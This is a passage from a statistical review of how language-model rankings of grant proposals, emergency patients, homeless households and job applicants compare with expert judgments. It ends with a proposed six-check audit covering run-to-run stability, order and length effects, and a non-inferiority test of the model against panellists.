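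Before rejecting a model with a low ζ, an organisation should repeat the small test several times with each pair in both orders. If most of the contradictions disappear, they came from random variation or order effects, and repeating the comparisons in the same way will improve the full ranking. If they remain, the candidates may be too close to separate, or the model may be weighing several criteria in a way that no single ranking can satisfy. Gupta and Kumar tried to repair the rankings by choosing the order that overturned the fewest verdicts, but this did not consistently improve agreement with human rankings.

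Sorting methods can hide circular verdicts, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Merge sort skips many of the comparisons that could reveal such a circle, so it returns an ordered list even if the model's verdicts conflict.

### A consistent bias passes both tests

A model that always prefers the longer résumé scores 1 on both ζ and tau, provided no two résumés are the same length. Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that their measures cannot detect a perfectly consistent bias. Their emergency records included each patient's race and gender, so a model that always put one group last could have scored well on both measures.

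In the rankings of Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o mini accepted only 12% of papers on learning theory, while human reviewers accepted 50%. However, it accepted 56% of robotics papers, compared with 32% for human reviewers. The papers it selected also covered less novel topics and came more often from a few prestigious institutions. To find out whether the model favours the institution or the quality of the work, an experimenter would have to change only the institution's name on each paper.

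## Do model rankings agree with experts as well as experts agree with one another?

Researchers compare model rankings with experts' judgments to look for biases that a coherent and stable ranking can hide. On research proposals, the most thoroughly tested model agrees with reviewers slightly less than they agree with one another. Results for emergency patients range from poor to about as good as a nurse's. Two small models barely agreed with official scores of homeless people's needs. Good comparisons for job applicants are scarce.

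### The right human benchmark

In the UK study *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Thelwall and colleagues found that scores from the best of six open-weight models, Google's Gemma 3 27B, correlated at 0.26 with the average of the reviewers' scores. Two individual reviewers' scores correlated at 0.24 with each other. The higher figure doesn't show that the model does better than a person, because an average of several reviewers' scores contains less random error than one reviewer's score and is therefore easier to agree with. A fair comparison would use the correlation between one more reviewer's scores and the same average.

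Suppose any two reviewers correlate at *r*, and each reviewer's scores have a variance of 1. The average of *k* reviewers then has a variance of (1 + (k − 1)r)/k, and its covariance with one more reviewer is *r*. Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives

correlation of one more reviewer with the average of k others = r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.24 and k = 3, the benchmark is 0.34, so the model's 0.26 is below it. The benchmark changes with the number of reviewers, which usually ranged from two to six per proposal.

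| Reviewers in the average | Gemma 3 27B | One more reviewer | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.81 |

Thelwall and colleagues got the 0.19 in the first row by comparing Gemma with individual reviewers. The other figures in that column follow from the same reasoning, and the one for three reviewers matches the 0.26 they observed.

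A judge who knew exactly what the reviewers' scores have in common and made no errors would correlate with a single reviewer at √r, or 0.49 (last column). A model can therefore agree with each expert better than the experts agree with one another. This doesn't necessarily make it a better judge of quality, because its scores may just contain less random error, for instance if they are averages over ten prompts.

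The gap between Gemma and a reviewer looks small when we compare proposals in pairs. Gemma's scores would agree with the reviewers' average on which of two proposals is better 57% to 61% of the time, depending on the funding call. An additional reviewer would agree about 61% of the time, and a coin toss would agree 50% of the time.

### Reviewers and panellists in the UK study

The proposals came from four calls in 2023, two run by EPSRC and two by the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC). Panellists also scored the shortlisted proposals before meeting to make the final ranking. The table shows mean correlations between individual scorers.

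| Call | Proposals | Gemma and a reviewer | Two reviewers | Gemma and a panellist | Two panellists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPSRC 1 | 524 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.51 |
| EPSRC 2 | 709 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| ESRC 1 | 282 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| ESRC 2 | 752 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Mean | | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.38 |

The model did much worse against panellists than against reviewers, but the comparison is unfair because panellists read the reviewers' scores and comments before scoring, and the model did not. If two panellists' scores each had a correlation of 0.62 with the average reviewer score and were otherwise unrelated, they would still correlate with each other at 0.62² = 0.38. A fair test would give the model the same reviews or have the panellists score without them. The shortlist also covers a narrower range of quality, which tends to lower every correlation.

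The model also received only two sections of each proposal, the vision and the approach, although the prompt asked it to assess the team, costs, ethics and data handling as well. UKRI kept the proposals in a secure environment without internet access, so the researchers could use only small and medium-sized models that run locally. Gemma 3 27B dates from 2025, and a larger or newer model with the full proposal might do better.

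Thelwall and colleagues suggest that a model could replace one reviewer in the first stage. Their correlations allow a rough estimate of how much this would reduce accuracy. If the model's errors are independent of the reviewers' errors, its score carries about half as much information about the reviewers' shared view as one more reviewer's score. The average of two reviewers correlates at 0.62 with that shared view. Adding the model, with the right weight, raises the correlation to 0.67, and adding a third reviewer instead of the model raises it to 0.70. So replacing the third reviewer with the model loses a little accuracy, but less than using only two reviewers.

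### Swedish fellowships and neutron experiments

*Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026) is a smaller study of much older proposals. It used 142 applications for Swedish medical fellowships from 1994, which are public under Swedish law. Gemma 3 27B's scores correlated at 0.33 with the experts' average scores when it read only titles and summaries, and at 0.24 when it read the full texts.

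Sandström and Thelwall infer that the models were guessing from patterns, because the models did about as well without the main text. This is plausible, but a summary states the research question and often the method, which are two of the three things the experts scored. The evidence that summaries work better is weak. With 142 proposals, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.33 runs from about 0.18 to 0.47, and Qwen 3 32B did equally well with or without the main text.

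Two panels scored 26 of the same proposals, and their scores correlated at 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.81), about twice the model's correlation with the first panel. However, a second panel is a harder benchmark than one reviewer. If each panel's score was the average of three independent reviewers' scores, a single reviewer from outside the panel would correlate with it at about 0.47.

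The models also agreed more with one another (an average correlation of 0.34) than with the experts (0.22). If two models' scores had in common only what they shared with the experts' scores, they would correlate at about 0.08. Most of the agreement between models must therefore come from something else, such as a common tendency to favour certain topics or styles. This makes agreement between several models poor evidence that their rankings reflect what experts would value.

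Correlations were much higher at the Spallation Neutron Source, where scientists apply for time on instruments. Ding and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Flash's rankings, based on head-to-head comparisons, with the reviewers' rankings in each application round for three instruments. The correlation ranged from 0.2 to 0.8 and was typically about 0.6. Chance could account for much of this spread. If the true correlation were 0.6, about 95% of rounds with 40 proposals would produce a correlation between 0.35 and 0.77.

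Ding and colleagues also report that removing 10% of the proposals as outliers raises the correlations to at least 0.5. The model and the reviewers disagreed most on these proposals, so removing them would raise almost any correlation. Two unrelated rankings would correlate at about 0.23 after the same treatment, and a correlation of 0.3 would rise to 0.5. The correlations for all the proposals are therefore a better measure of agreement.

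Even those figures are probably too high because of how the researchers broke ties. When reviewers gave several proposals the same score, the researchers put them in the model's order, and they used the reviewers' scores to break ties in the model's ranking. Suppose reviewers sort a large number of proposals into five equal tied groups, and the model's ranking is unrelated to theirs. Putting each group in the model's order would create a correlation of 0.20. The effect in the real data depends on how many proposals tied.

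The study did not measure how well two reviewers of the same proposal agreed, so it cannot show whether 0.6 is better or worse than another reviewer would achieve.

### Emergency patients

The largest triage study, *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026), covers 39,375 visits to a hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece, between June 2024 and July 2025. It compared seven models with the Emergency Severity Index levels that physicians had assigned. The models' results differed widely.

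| Model | Weighted kappa | Exact agreement |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 0.47 | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.40 | 48% |
| Qwen 3 | 0.30 | 37% |
| Grok 4.0 | 0.26 | 34% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 0.26 | 40% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 0.18 | 40% |

Gemini matched the physician's exact urgency level much less often than DeepSeek did, but had almost the same weighted kappa. GPT-5 Instant was close to Gemini on exact agreement but had a much lower kappa. All seven models tended to rate patients as more urgent than the physicians did.

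Disagreement among physicians probably does not explain the low figures. If the physicians in Thessaloniki were as consistent as the raters in the meta-analysis of this scale (0.79), an error-free judge could reach √0.79 = 0.89. But the physicians had also seen the patients, while the models received a short translated description that sometimes lacked vital signs. No second physician rated the same descriptions, so the study cannot show how well a person would have done with the same information.

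The Hong Kong study by Wong and Wong handles this better. Two senior nurses read the same notes as the model, without knowing the original triage decision, and their agreement with each other was 0.89. A third nurse settled their disagreements, and DeepSeek-V3's agreement with the resulting consensus was 0.80. Wong and Wong then built a system that used the same model but also looked up the local triage guidelines and similar cases among 3,000 past visits, and agreement rose to 0.90.

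Wong and Wong compare this 0.90 with the 0.89 between the nurses, and conclude that the system is at most 0.05 worse than a nurse, a margin they had set beforehand. But the system's figure measures agreement with a consensus, which contains less error than one nurse's judgment. If the consensus is treated as an average of two nurses' judgments, the formula gives 0.91 for another nurse's agreement with it, and the system is still within 0.05 of that.

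The conclusion is less certain than the reported confidence interval of 0.901 to 0.904 suggests, because that interval covers only variation between five runs on the same 236 patients. When the researchers grouped the five levels into three and resampled the patients, the interval was 0.84 to 0.92, so a new group of patients could give a noticeably different result.

DeepSeek-V3 on its own reached a kappa of 0.80 in Hong Kong, while the closely related DeepSeek v3.1 reached 0.47 in Thessaloniki. Much of that gap probably comes from differences in the notes, the mix of patients and the quality of the reference labels. A hospital therefore cannot use a published kappa to predict how well a model will do on its own patients.

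In one newer study, GPT-5.2 agreed with each of two nurses slightly more than the nurses agreed with each other. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Emergency Triage Using Synthetic Clinical Dialogues*, from October 2026, had all three triage the same 50 cases. The nurses' kappa with each other was 0.84, and GPT-5.2's was 0.85 with one nurse and 0.87 with the other.

The cases probably contained hints about the correct triage level. They combined real patient records with conversations between nurse and patient that GPT-4.1 had invented. The researchers told GPT-4.1 the correct level and how patients at each level should behave. They checked 50 of the conversations and found no clinical facts that weren't already in the records. Yet across 1,000 cases, adding the conversations raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 42% to 71% and its kappa from 0.67 to 0.90. For patients at the most urgent level,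 accuracy rose from 9.5% to 93%. If the conversations added no facts, the way GPT-4.1 wrote them must have hinted at the level. The figures without conversations are a better guide to GPT-5.2's ability.

Experts can also disagree much more than they did in Hong Kong. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, a study of about 1,500 children, nurses chose the same triage level as physicians for 53% of patients (kappa 0.42), ChatGPT 4o for 76% (0.69) and Grok 3 for 47% (0.31). This does not establish that ChatGPT 4o triages better than nurses, because the study took the physicians' level as correct. When nurses and physicians differ this much, the result depends heavily on whose judgment is the standard.

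### Households that need housing

Pokharel and colleagues compared Llama 3 8B's and DeepSeek 7B's rankings of the homeless households in St. Louis with two official scores. One is the VI-SPDAT, a questionnaire that more than a thousand North American communities have used to measure vulnerability. The other measures medical frailty. The correlations ranged from −0.20 to 0.22 across both models, two runs and three groups of households.

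These models' rankings varied greatly between runs, which limits how closely they can agree with any other ranking. Llama's two rankings of single adults correlated at 0.25, so neither could be expected to correlate with an official score at more than √0.25 = 0.5. Both correlated with the official score, the VI-SPDAT, at about −0.18. Averaging over many runs would remove the noise but increase the disagreement, bringing the correlation to about −0.37.

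The models may also have applied a different principle. Federal policy requires homelessness services to consider vulnerability, but the prompt only asked which household should have priority for transitional housing. In a separate test, Pokharel and colleagues gave eight mostly larger models only each household's predicted risk of needing homeless services again. Seven favoured households at lower risk, where help seemed more likely to succeed, and GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured those at higher risk. We would expect a model that ranks households by chance of success to have low agreement with a vulnerability score.

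The researchers also checked how well each ranking predicted which households caseworkers had placed in intensive housing programmes. They used the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen household that received a place ranks above a randomly chosen one that did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Group | VI-SPDAT | Medical frailty | Llama, two runs | DeepSeek, two runs |
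|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.62, 0.62 | 0.52, 0.51 |
| Families | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.52, 0.54 | 0.51, 0.54 |
| Young people | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.51, 0.53 | 0.54, 0.51 |

Neither the official scores nor the models predicted much about placements, except for single adults. Placements also depend on which housing is free, so no ranking could predict them well. The official scores had an advantage over the models because caseworkers are supposed to use them.

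All 18 AUCs are above 0.5, which is odd because many are so close to 0.5 that chance should have put some below it. The researchers may have reported each AUC in whichever direction came out above 0.5. If so, Llama's 0.62 for single adults could mean that it tended to rank people who received help below those who didn't, which would fit its negative correlation with the VI-SPDAT. This is a guess, but it is a reason not to read the 0.62 as partial success.

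### Job applicants

A good hiring study would have several recruiters and a model independently rank the same applicants, then compare the model with each recruiter and the recruiters with one another. The closest result is from *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), in which human experts and a language model scored people's conflict resolution and project management from conversations. Pairs of experts agreed with a kappa of 0.45 to 0.64, even after several rounds of training on the scale, and the model agreed with experts about equally well.

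*Evaluating AI Recruitment Sourcing Tools by Human Preference* (2025) had eight recruiters and a model choose the better of two candidate profiles for the same searches. Recruiters who agreed with the majority more often also agreed with the model more often, which the paper takes as strong support for the model. But this correlation doesn't show how often the model was right. Suppose three recruiters agree with the majority 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, and with the model 52%, 54% and 56% of the time. The two rates would be perfectly correlated, but the model would agree with recruiters only slightly more often than if it chose at random.

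Comparing mean scores has a similar weakness, because two judges can have the same mean and rank applicants in opposite orders. *Signal or Noise?* (Varshney and Ganuthula, 2025) compared Claude, GPT and Gemini with three recruitment experts by testing whether their mean scores differed. Such a difference doesn't show that the rankings differ either, since adding the same amount to all of a judge's scores changes the mean but not the ranking.

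*Building Interpretable Feature Representations for Resume-Vacancy Matching by Distilling Production LLM Signals* (2026) reports the highest agreement of any of these studies, but the result is also the least informative. GPT-5.2 mini's labels matched recruiters' decisions on 924 of 927 features of applications, such as whether an applicant's seniority suited the job. The recruiters saw the deployed system's prediction before they recorded their own decision, and could simply confirm it. The paper describes the result as operational consistency, not blinded accuracy.

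Some researchers avoid paying recruiters by using other models as the standard. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026) used several OpenAI models to imitate differences between recruiters, and found limited agreement among the models. Such a test can show whether a small model reproduces a larger one's judgments, but not whether either agrees with a recruiter, particularly as the Swedish results suggest that models share tendencies that experts lack.

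### What agreement proves when experts disagree

A model's scores can agree with experts' scores for reasons other than merit. Suppose 12% of the variation in each reviewer's scores comes from the quality of the proposal, 12% from the reputation of the applicant's university and 76% from errors unique to that reviewer. Two reviewers' scores would then correlate at 0.24, as in the UK data. The scores of a model that measured only the university's reputation would correlate with each reviewer's at √0.12 = 0.35. The model would agree with reviewers better than they agree with one another, but its ranking would be unrelated to quality unless more reputable universities also sent better proposals.

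The Swedish fellowships illustrate the risk. Sandström and Thelwall chose them partly because a famous 1997 analysis by Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold found that women had to be substantially more productive than men to get comparable scores from these reviewers. A model that perfectly reproduced the reviewers' scores would also have reproduced that disparity.

Disagreement is also hard to interpret. If a model disagrees with one reviewer, the reviewer may well be wrong, since a single score is mostly noise. An error by the model is much more likely when it disagrees with five reviewers who scored independently and all agree, unless the five share a bias. An organisation can learn more from reading the files where this happens than from measuring the correlation more precisely. Ding and colleagues similarly suggest sending the proposals they called outliers to the review committee.

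### Studies that use later outcomes

Later events can provide a standard that does not depend on the experts' opinions. Wong and Wong had outcome records for 226 of their patients. They counted 130 cases as serious because the patient needed hospital admission or substantial acute treatment, or had signs of life-threatening illness. They counted the other 96 as mild. The table compares the nurses' original decisions with those of the two versions of DeepSeek-V3.

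| | Serious cases placed in the three most urgent levels | Mild cases placed in the two least urgent levels |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses on duty | 117 of 130 | 78 of 96 |
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 122 of 130 | 66 of 96 |
| DeepSeek-V3 with guidelines and past cases | 124 of 130 | 77 of 96 |

The full system recognised seven more of the serious cases than the nurses did and misjudged only one more of the mild ones. None of the three placed any of the 13 most severe cases in the two least urgent levels. These results are better evidence for the system than its kappa, though they come from one hospital. The outcomes also depended partly on the nurses, because staff treated patients according to the level a nurse had assigned. That would tend to make the nurses' decisions look better, so it does not explain the system's advantage.

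Ding and colleagues counted the publications from accepted research proposals and scored each ranking from 0 to 1, with higher scores when the most productive proposals ranked near the top. For one instrument, the model scored 0.48 and the reviewers 0.47. For another, they scored 0.54 and 0.51. The researchers conclude that the model is no worse than reviewers at finding proposals likely to lead to publications. But a random order would score 0.5 on average, so neither the model nor the reviewers did noticeably better than chance.

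The reviewers' judgments may still have been useful. Rejected proposals got no instrument time and so produced no data, which leaves only the accepted ones to compare. Reviewers may be good at separating strong proposals from weak ones and still be unable to predict which of the strong ones will lead to the most papers. Luck also affects the outcome. Thelwall and colleagues give the example of a sound idea for a vaccine that researchers have to abandon because of unexpected side effects.

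A partial lottery would allow a better test. Some funders already draw lots among proposals that pass a first review. Within that group, neither the reviewers' ranking nor the model's affects who gets funded. A funder could therefore record both rankings before the draw and check years later which better predicted how the funded projects turned out.

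## Which statistical checks would show that a ranking is as reliable as a panel's?

Before a model affects anyone, an employer, hospital or funder can run it as often as it likes on past case files that a panel has already scored. The first five of the six audit checks below need only these files, and the last also needs scores from at least three experts who judged independently.

| Check | What changes | What to compute | When the ranking fails |
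|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Repeat runs | Nothing: same files, order, prompt and frozen model version | Correlation between runs, and how many selected people a repeat replaces | A repeat replaces more people than the limit |
| 2. New orders | The order of the files | Places lost or gained by position, from a regression of rank on position | Moving a file from top to bottom shifts its rank by more than the limit |
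| 3. Length | The length of each file, with the facts fixed | Places gained each time the length doubles | The gain may exceed the limit |
| 4. List size | The number of rivals: the same ten people in lists of 10, 40 and 160 | Agreement on the relative order of the ten | Their order changes more between list sizes than repeat runs can explain |
| 5. Cut-off | Nothing new: this check reuses the earlier runs | How often each person lands above the cut-off | More people have uncertain results than staff can review |
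| 6. Experts | The model takes one panellist's place | How well each agrees with the rest of the panel | The model may be worse by more than the margin |

### Before the first run

The organisation should fix every limit before it sees any results, because it is easy to find a reason to accept a result that narrowly fails. For the first check, the human evidence suggests a maximum. The average score of three NIH reviewers had a reliability of 0.61. Under the normal model used earlier, if such a panel chose 100 of 200 proposals, a second panel would replace about 29 of them. A language model that replaces more than 29 when it is rerun is less stable than that panel. One that replaces fewer is not necessarily as reliable, because two runs of one model are not equivalent to two different panels. The limit should therefore be well below 29, and the examples here use 15.

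The audit should cover the whole procedure the organisation plans to use, including the prompt, the temperature, the ranking method and the software that extracts the text. Roy and colleagues recommend validating the model and the decision rule together for each type of job. The files should span the same range of quality as the real pool, because reliability differs greatly between a shortlist and a full set of applications.

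If staff still need to choose a prompt, they should do so on a separate set of past cases. If they try ten prompts and keep the one that agrees best with the panel, its high agreement will be partly due to luck, so it will usually do worse on new cases.

### Repeat runs and new orders

The check on repeat runs uses the same files in the same order, at the temperature the organisation will use in practice. The check is needed even at a temperature of 0. Roy and colleagues used that setting and called each model 20 times per résumé to allow for differences between calls.

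The organisation should report who crosses the cut-off as well as the correlation, since Zhao and Li's scores showed that the ICC can be excellent even when many results change. If the model compares files in pairs, the organisation should also report ζ, which measures contradictions within a run, as Pokharel and colleagues recommend.

For the order check, staff could put the files in ten random orders and run each order twice. They then fit

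rank = the person's own level + b × position in the prompt

Each person appears in many positions, so the regression compares the same person's ranks across positions, and strong candidates who happened to be listed near the top do not distort *b*. In a list of 40, a *b* of 0.2 means that being listed last instead of first lowers a person's rank by 39 × 0.2 = 7.8 places.

A straight line fitted to rank against prompt position can miss an order effect. If being listed first helps strong files and hurts weak ones, as in the tests by Yin and colleagues, the two slopes can cancel out. A preference for the middle of the list also produces no slope. Staff should therefore compare average ranks at the top, middle and bottom of the prompt, separately for strong and weak files.

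Du and Liu move one résumé through every position, which suits a test with one known good candidate. For a list of 40, however, this design takes 40 runs to learn about one file, while each run in a random order gives information about all 40.

### Splitting the variation by source

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and two colleagues introduced in 1963, turns the results of these two checks into a plan for the final ranking. It splits the variation in scores by source, and each part is called a variance component. In this example there are three:

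- *Person*: differences between people that remain in every order and run.
- *Person-by-order*: changes that appear when the order changes, lifting some people and lowering others.
- *Person-by-run*: changes between two runs of the same order.

Suppose scores within a run have a variance of 1.8, and two runs correlate at 0.833 when they use the same order and at 0.556 when they use different orders. The person component is the variance that runs share even when their orders differ, which is 0.556 × 1.8 = 1.0. Runs in the same order also share the person-by-order component, which is (0.833 − 0.556) × 1.8 = 0.5. The remaining 0.3 is the person-by-run component.

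Averaging over several orders and runs leaves the person component alone and shrinks the other two:

reliability = person / (person + person-by-order / number of orders + person-by-run / number of runs)

One run has a reliability of 1.0 / (1.0 + 0.5 + 0.3) = 0.56. Averaging ten runs that use the same order reduces only the last component, which gives 1.0 / (1.0 + 0.5 + 0.03) = 0.65. If each of the ten runs uses a new order, both error components shrink and the reliability is 1.0 / (1.0 + 0.05 + 0.03) = 0.93. The last column uses the earlier formula for the overlap between two top halves.

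| Procedure | Reliability | People replaced by a repeat in new orders, of 100 selected from 200 |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 0.56 | 31 |
| Ten runs, all in one order | 0.65 | 27 |
| Ten runs, each in a fresh order | 0.93 | 12 |

Ten runs cost the same whether or not staff reshuffle the files between runs, but reshuffling more than halves the number of people whose result changes. Even a thousand runs in one order could not raise the reliability above 1.0 / 1.5 = 0.67. With a new order for each run, seven runs are enough to keep replacements within the limit of 15. Repeating an order is useful only in the audit, where it separates the effect of order from the variation between runs.

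### Prompts and models as sources of error

The wording of the prompt and the choice of model can be treated in the same way. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) works through an example with 120 short texts by learners of English. Three models score every text five times under each of four wordings of the same instructions, which makes 7,200 scores. The data are simulated, so they illustrate the method and are not estimates for real models.

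Repeated runs of one model with one prompt agreed at about 0.93, but when Kishore counted differences between prompts and models as error, the reliability of a single score was only 0.74. Averaging five runs of the same prompt and model raised this to 0.78, while four calls spread over two prompts and two models reached 0.88.

A funder that will use only these three models can treat them as *fixed*, so that the choice of model doesn't count as error. The reliability of the average over four prompts and three models then rises from 0.93 to 0.98. The higher figure measures how consistently these three models would rank the texts under other wordings, but it doesn't show that another good model would agree. Prompt wording is harder to treat as fixed, because an applicant who loses out under one wording could fairly object that an equally good wording would have given a different result.

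Three models are also too few to show how much models in general differ. In Kishore's example, the estimate for the differences in severity between models was 0.08, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 4.1. Extra prompts are easy to add, and Kishore recommends six to ten wordings that two experts have confirmed to be equivalent.

Differences in raters' severity matter only if the cut-off is a fixed mark. In Kishore's example, counting them as error lowers the reliability of a single score from 0.74 to 0.67.

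The largest source of error differs between tasks, so a small pilot is worth running to find it. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) analysed how models judge the safety of chatbot answers. The choice of judging model accounted for 44% of the uncertainty in the average rating, and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. Using three prompts and three judges cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. The full design, with five prompts and eight repeats, cost 120 times as much as the simplest one and reduced the error by only another 5%. These shares of uncertainty apply to an average rating and may differ for a ranking of individual applicants.

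Reliability can also differ between groups of people. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) describes earlier work in which an automatic essay scorer was about as reliable as human raters for most young pupils, but pupils who struggled with writing needed more tasks or ratings to get equally reliable scores. An organisation should therefore compute the components separately for each group it is concerned about, if it has enough files.

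### Errors that no number of runs removes

The person component includes everything that raises a person's score in every run and every order, whether that is merit or a model's preference for long files, certain names or polished prose. A stronger bias even raises the measured reliability, because it adds to the persistent differences between people's scores.

Kishore built such a bias into the simulation by making the models, but not the human raters, give longer texts higher scores. The models' average score over four prompts and three models still had a reliability of 0.93 and correlated at 0.88 with the human average. By the usual standards, the models agreed with the people at least as well as the people agreed with one another.

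Kishore found the length bias by subtracting the human average from the model's score for each text and regressing the difference on length. For each standard deviation of extra length, about ten words, the model's score rose by 0.23 points relative to the human average, on a scale from 0 to 5. This check takes almost no extra work if expert scores are available. It can give a false alarm if the model's scores are more spread out than the experts', because the difference then grows with anything related to ability. Adding the experts' average to the regression reduces this problem. The check also misses any preference for longer texts that the experts share with the model.

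Rewriting files avoids both problems. Staff could prepare a short and a long version of each of 40 files and have someone check that the facts match. Each run would use the short version for a random half of the people and the long version for the rest. Adding c × log₂(number of words) to the regression of rank on position then gives *c*, the number of places a file gains when its length doubles. Assigning the versions at random stops stronger candidates from tending to have longer files, the flaw that makes a length adjustment based on the original files unreliable.

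This design can use the same runs as the order check, with the versions chosen afresh for each run. It also measures how much an applicant gains over rivals who did not lengthen their files, which Chen and Xiao's test could not. Chen and Xiao recommend that audits check whether stronger candidates rank higher and whether the result holds when the same evidence is presented in another form. Staff can make both checks here by including some pairs in which one candidate is clearly better qualified.

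### The same ten people in longer lists

The check on list size is needed only if the model sees several files at once, as in *Overwhelmed by Choice*, where accuracy fell as the list grew.

A single group of ten gives an imprecise answer. It contains only 45 pairs, and two unrelated rankings of ten people typically have a Kendall's tau about 0.25 above or below zero. Averaging tau over sixteen groups cuts this chance variation to about 0.06. Staff can divide 160 files at random into sixteen groups of ten and have the model rank each group separately, then merge the groups into four lists of 40, and those into one list of 160. This takes only 21 calls (16 + 4 + 1), and the model reads each file three times.

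Staff should have the model rank both the short and the long list several times, in random orders, because its ranking of the ten files will change somewhat even between two runs of the same list. Suppose the rankings of the ten correlate at 0.90 between runs of the short list and at 0.70 between runs of the long one. If the long list only added random error, the rankings from the two lists should correlate at about √(0.90 × 0.70) = 0.79. A correlation of 0.60 would mean that the model favours different people in a longer list, and more runs would not fix that. The organisation could switch to smaller groups or score the files one at a time, then repeat the audit.

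### The band of uncertain cases

The runs from the earlier checks also show how often each person lands above the cut-off. The result is stable for people who make it in nearly every run or almost none. Human readers should decide the cases in between, where the result depends on chance.

The band should reflect the final procedure, which averages several runs. Estimating it requires no further calls to the model. A computer draws ten of the available runs at random, allowing repeats, averages each person's scores, and records who makes the cut-off. It does this a thousand times, then calculates the percentage of draws in which each person made the cut-off. These percentages are rough if there are only a few runs to draw from.

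Suppose the organisation selects 100 of 200 people and counts anyone between 10% and 90% as uncertain. With the variance components from the example, a single run would leave about 75% of the people in that band. Averaging ten runs in fresh orders would give a reliability of 0.93 but still leave about 28%, or 57 people, in the band. The model would then clearly select 71 or 72 people, and human readers would fill the remaining 28 or 29 places from the 57.

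Checking only whether a few runs disagree would miss many of these people. Someone who makes the cut-off in 80% of runs has an 11% chance of making it in ten runs in a row. The organisation also can't rely on the model to point out close calls, because Castleman and Shen found that models did not reliably decline to choose when two candidates were equally qualified.

Results for people outside the band are stable but may still be wrong, so the organisation should also have readers assess a random sample of these people without seeing the model's decision. If readers find no mistakes among 100 clear rejections, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. In the "la Caixa" Foundation's 2022 trial, one of the 86 proposals marked for rejection eventually won. That is a rate of 1.2%, but the 95% interval reaches about 6%.

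### Replacing one panellist with the model

The comparison with experts uses a *non-inferiority test*, which shows whether the model is worse than a single panellist by no more than a margin fixed beforehand.

1. Leave out one panellist and average the scores of the others.
2. Compute the rank correlation between the excluded panellist's scores and that average, and then between the model's scores and the same average.
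3. Subtract the panellist's correlation from the model's. Repeat this for every panellist and average the differences.
4. Draw a new sample of the same size from the applicants, allowing repeats, and keep all the scores for each applicant together. Repeat steps 1 to 3, and do this several thousand times.
5. Find the value that 2.5% of the resampled differences fall below. This is the lower confidence limit. With a margin of 0.10, the model passes if the limit is above −0.10.

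The resampling in step 4 shows how much the result depends on which applicants happened to be in the audit. Resampling the model's runs instead would make the interval too narrow, as it did for Wong and Wong.

In the UK grant data, whether the model passes depends on the margin. From the correlations reported by Yusuf and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B should correlate at about 0.24 with the average of two reviewers, and a third reviewer at about 0.31. The difference is −0.07, with a 95% interval of about −0.12 to −0.02 for 2,267 proposals. The model would pass with a margin of 0.15 but fail with one of 0.10.

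The margin should depend on how much agreement the organisation is willing to lose. With a margin of 0.10, a judge can pass with about two-thirds of the agreement that a reviewer has with the other reviewers. If the margin is above 0.31, random numbers would pass, given enough proposals.

### The alternative annotator test and its successor

In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a similar test for any task in which people label or score items. It also leaves out one person at a time, but it compares the model with that person on each item separately and calculates the share of items on which each is at least as close as the other to the remaining people's answers. The model beats the person if its share is significantly higher than the person's share minus a margin, which they set at 0.2 for experts and 0.1 for crowd workers. The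 model passes if it beats at least half of the people, after a correction for running several tests.

Suppose that, on 100 files, the model is at least as close as the excluded expert on 62, and the expert is at least as close as the model on 70. The expert's lead of 8 percentage points is within the margin of 20, but the standard error is about 8 points, so the model narrowly fails. With the same shares on 200 files, it would pass against this expert. The margin is generous, because the model can pass even when the expert is closer noticeably more often.

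Closeness is the wrong measure for ranking, because a program could pass by giving every proposal the average mark, which doesn't rank them at all. If reviewers' scores correlate at 0.24, as in the UK data, then under the normal model this program would be closer than the excluded reviewer to the other two reviewers on about 61% of proposals. This is because a reviewer's mark is often far from the others' marks, while the average mark rarely is.

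Calderon and colleagues' results show a similar pattern. On a set of summaries scored from 1 to 5, Mistral 7B had the lowest correlation with the human scores (0.12) but was at least as close as a human on 62% of items, the highest share of any model. GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.54 but was at least as close on only 48% of items. The two measures put the models in nearly opposite orders, although none of the models passed on this set without examples in the prompt. A test for selection should therefore use rank correlations, as in the steps above.

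The test also needs each person to have scored at least 30 items, which is a problem in grant review, where most reviewers read only a few proposals. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem. It draws three human scores for each item, replaces one at random with the model's score, and compares agreement in the mixed panel with agreement in the all-human panel. It repeats this for many resamples of the items. The default margin allows disagreement (1 minus agreement) to rise by 10%.

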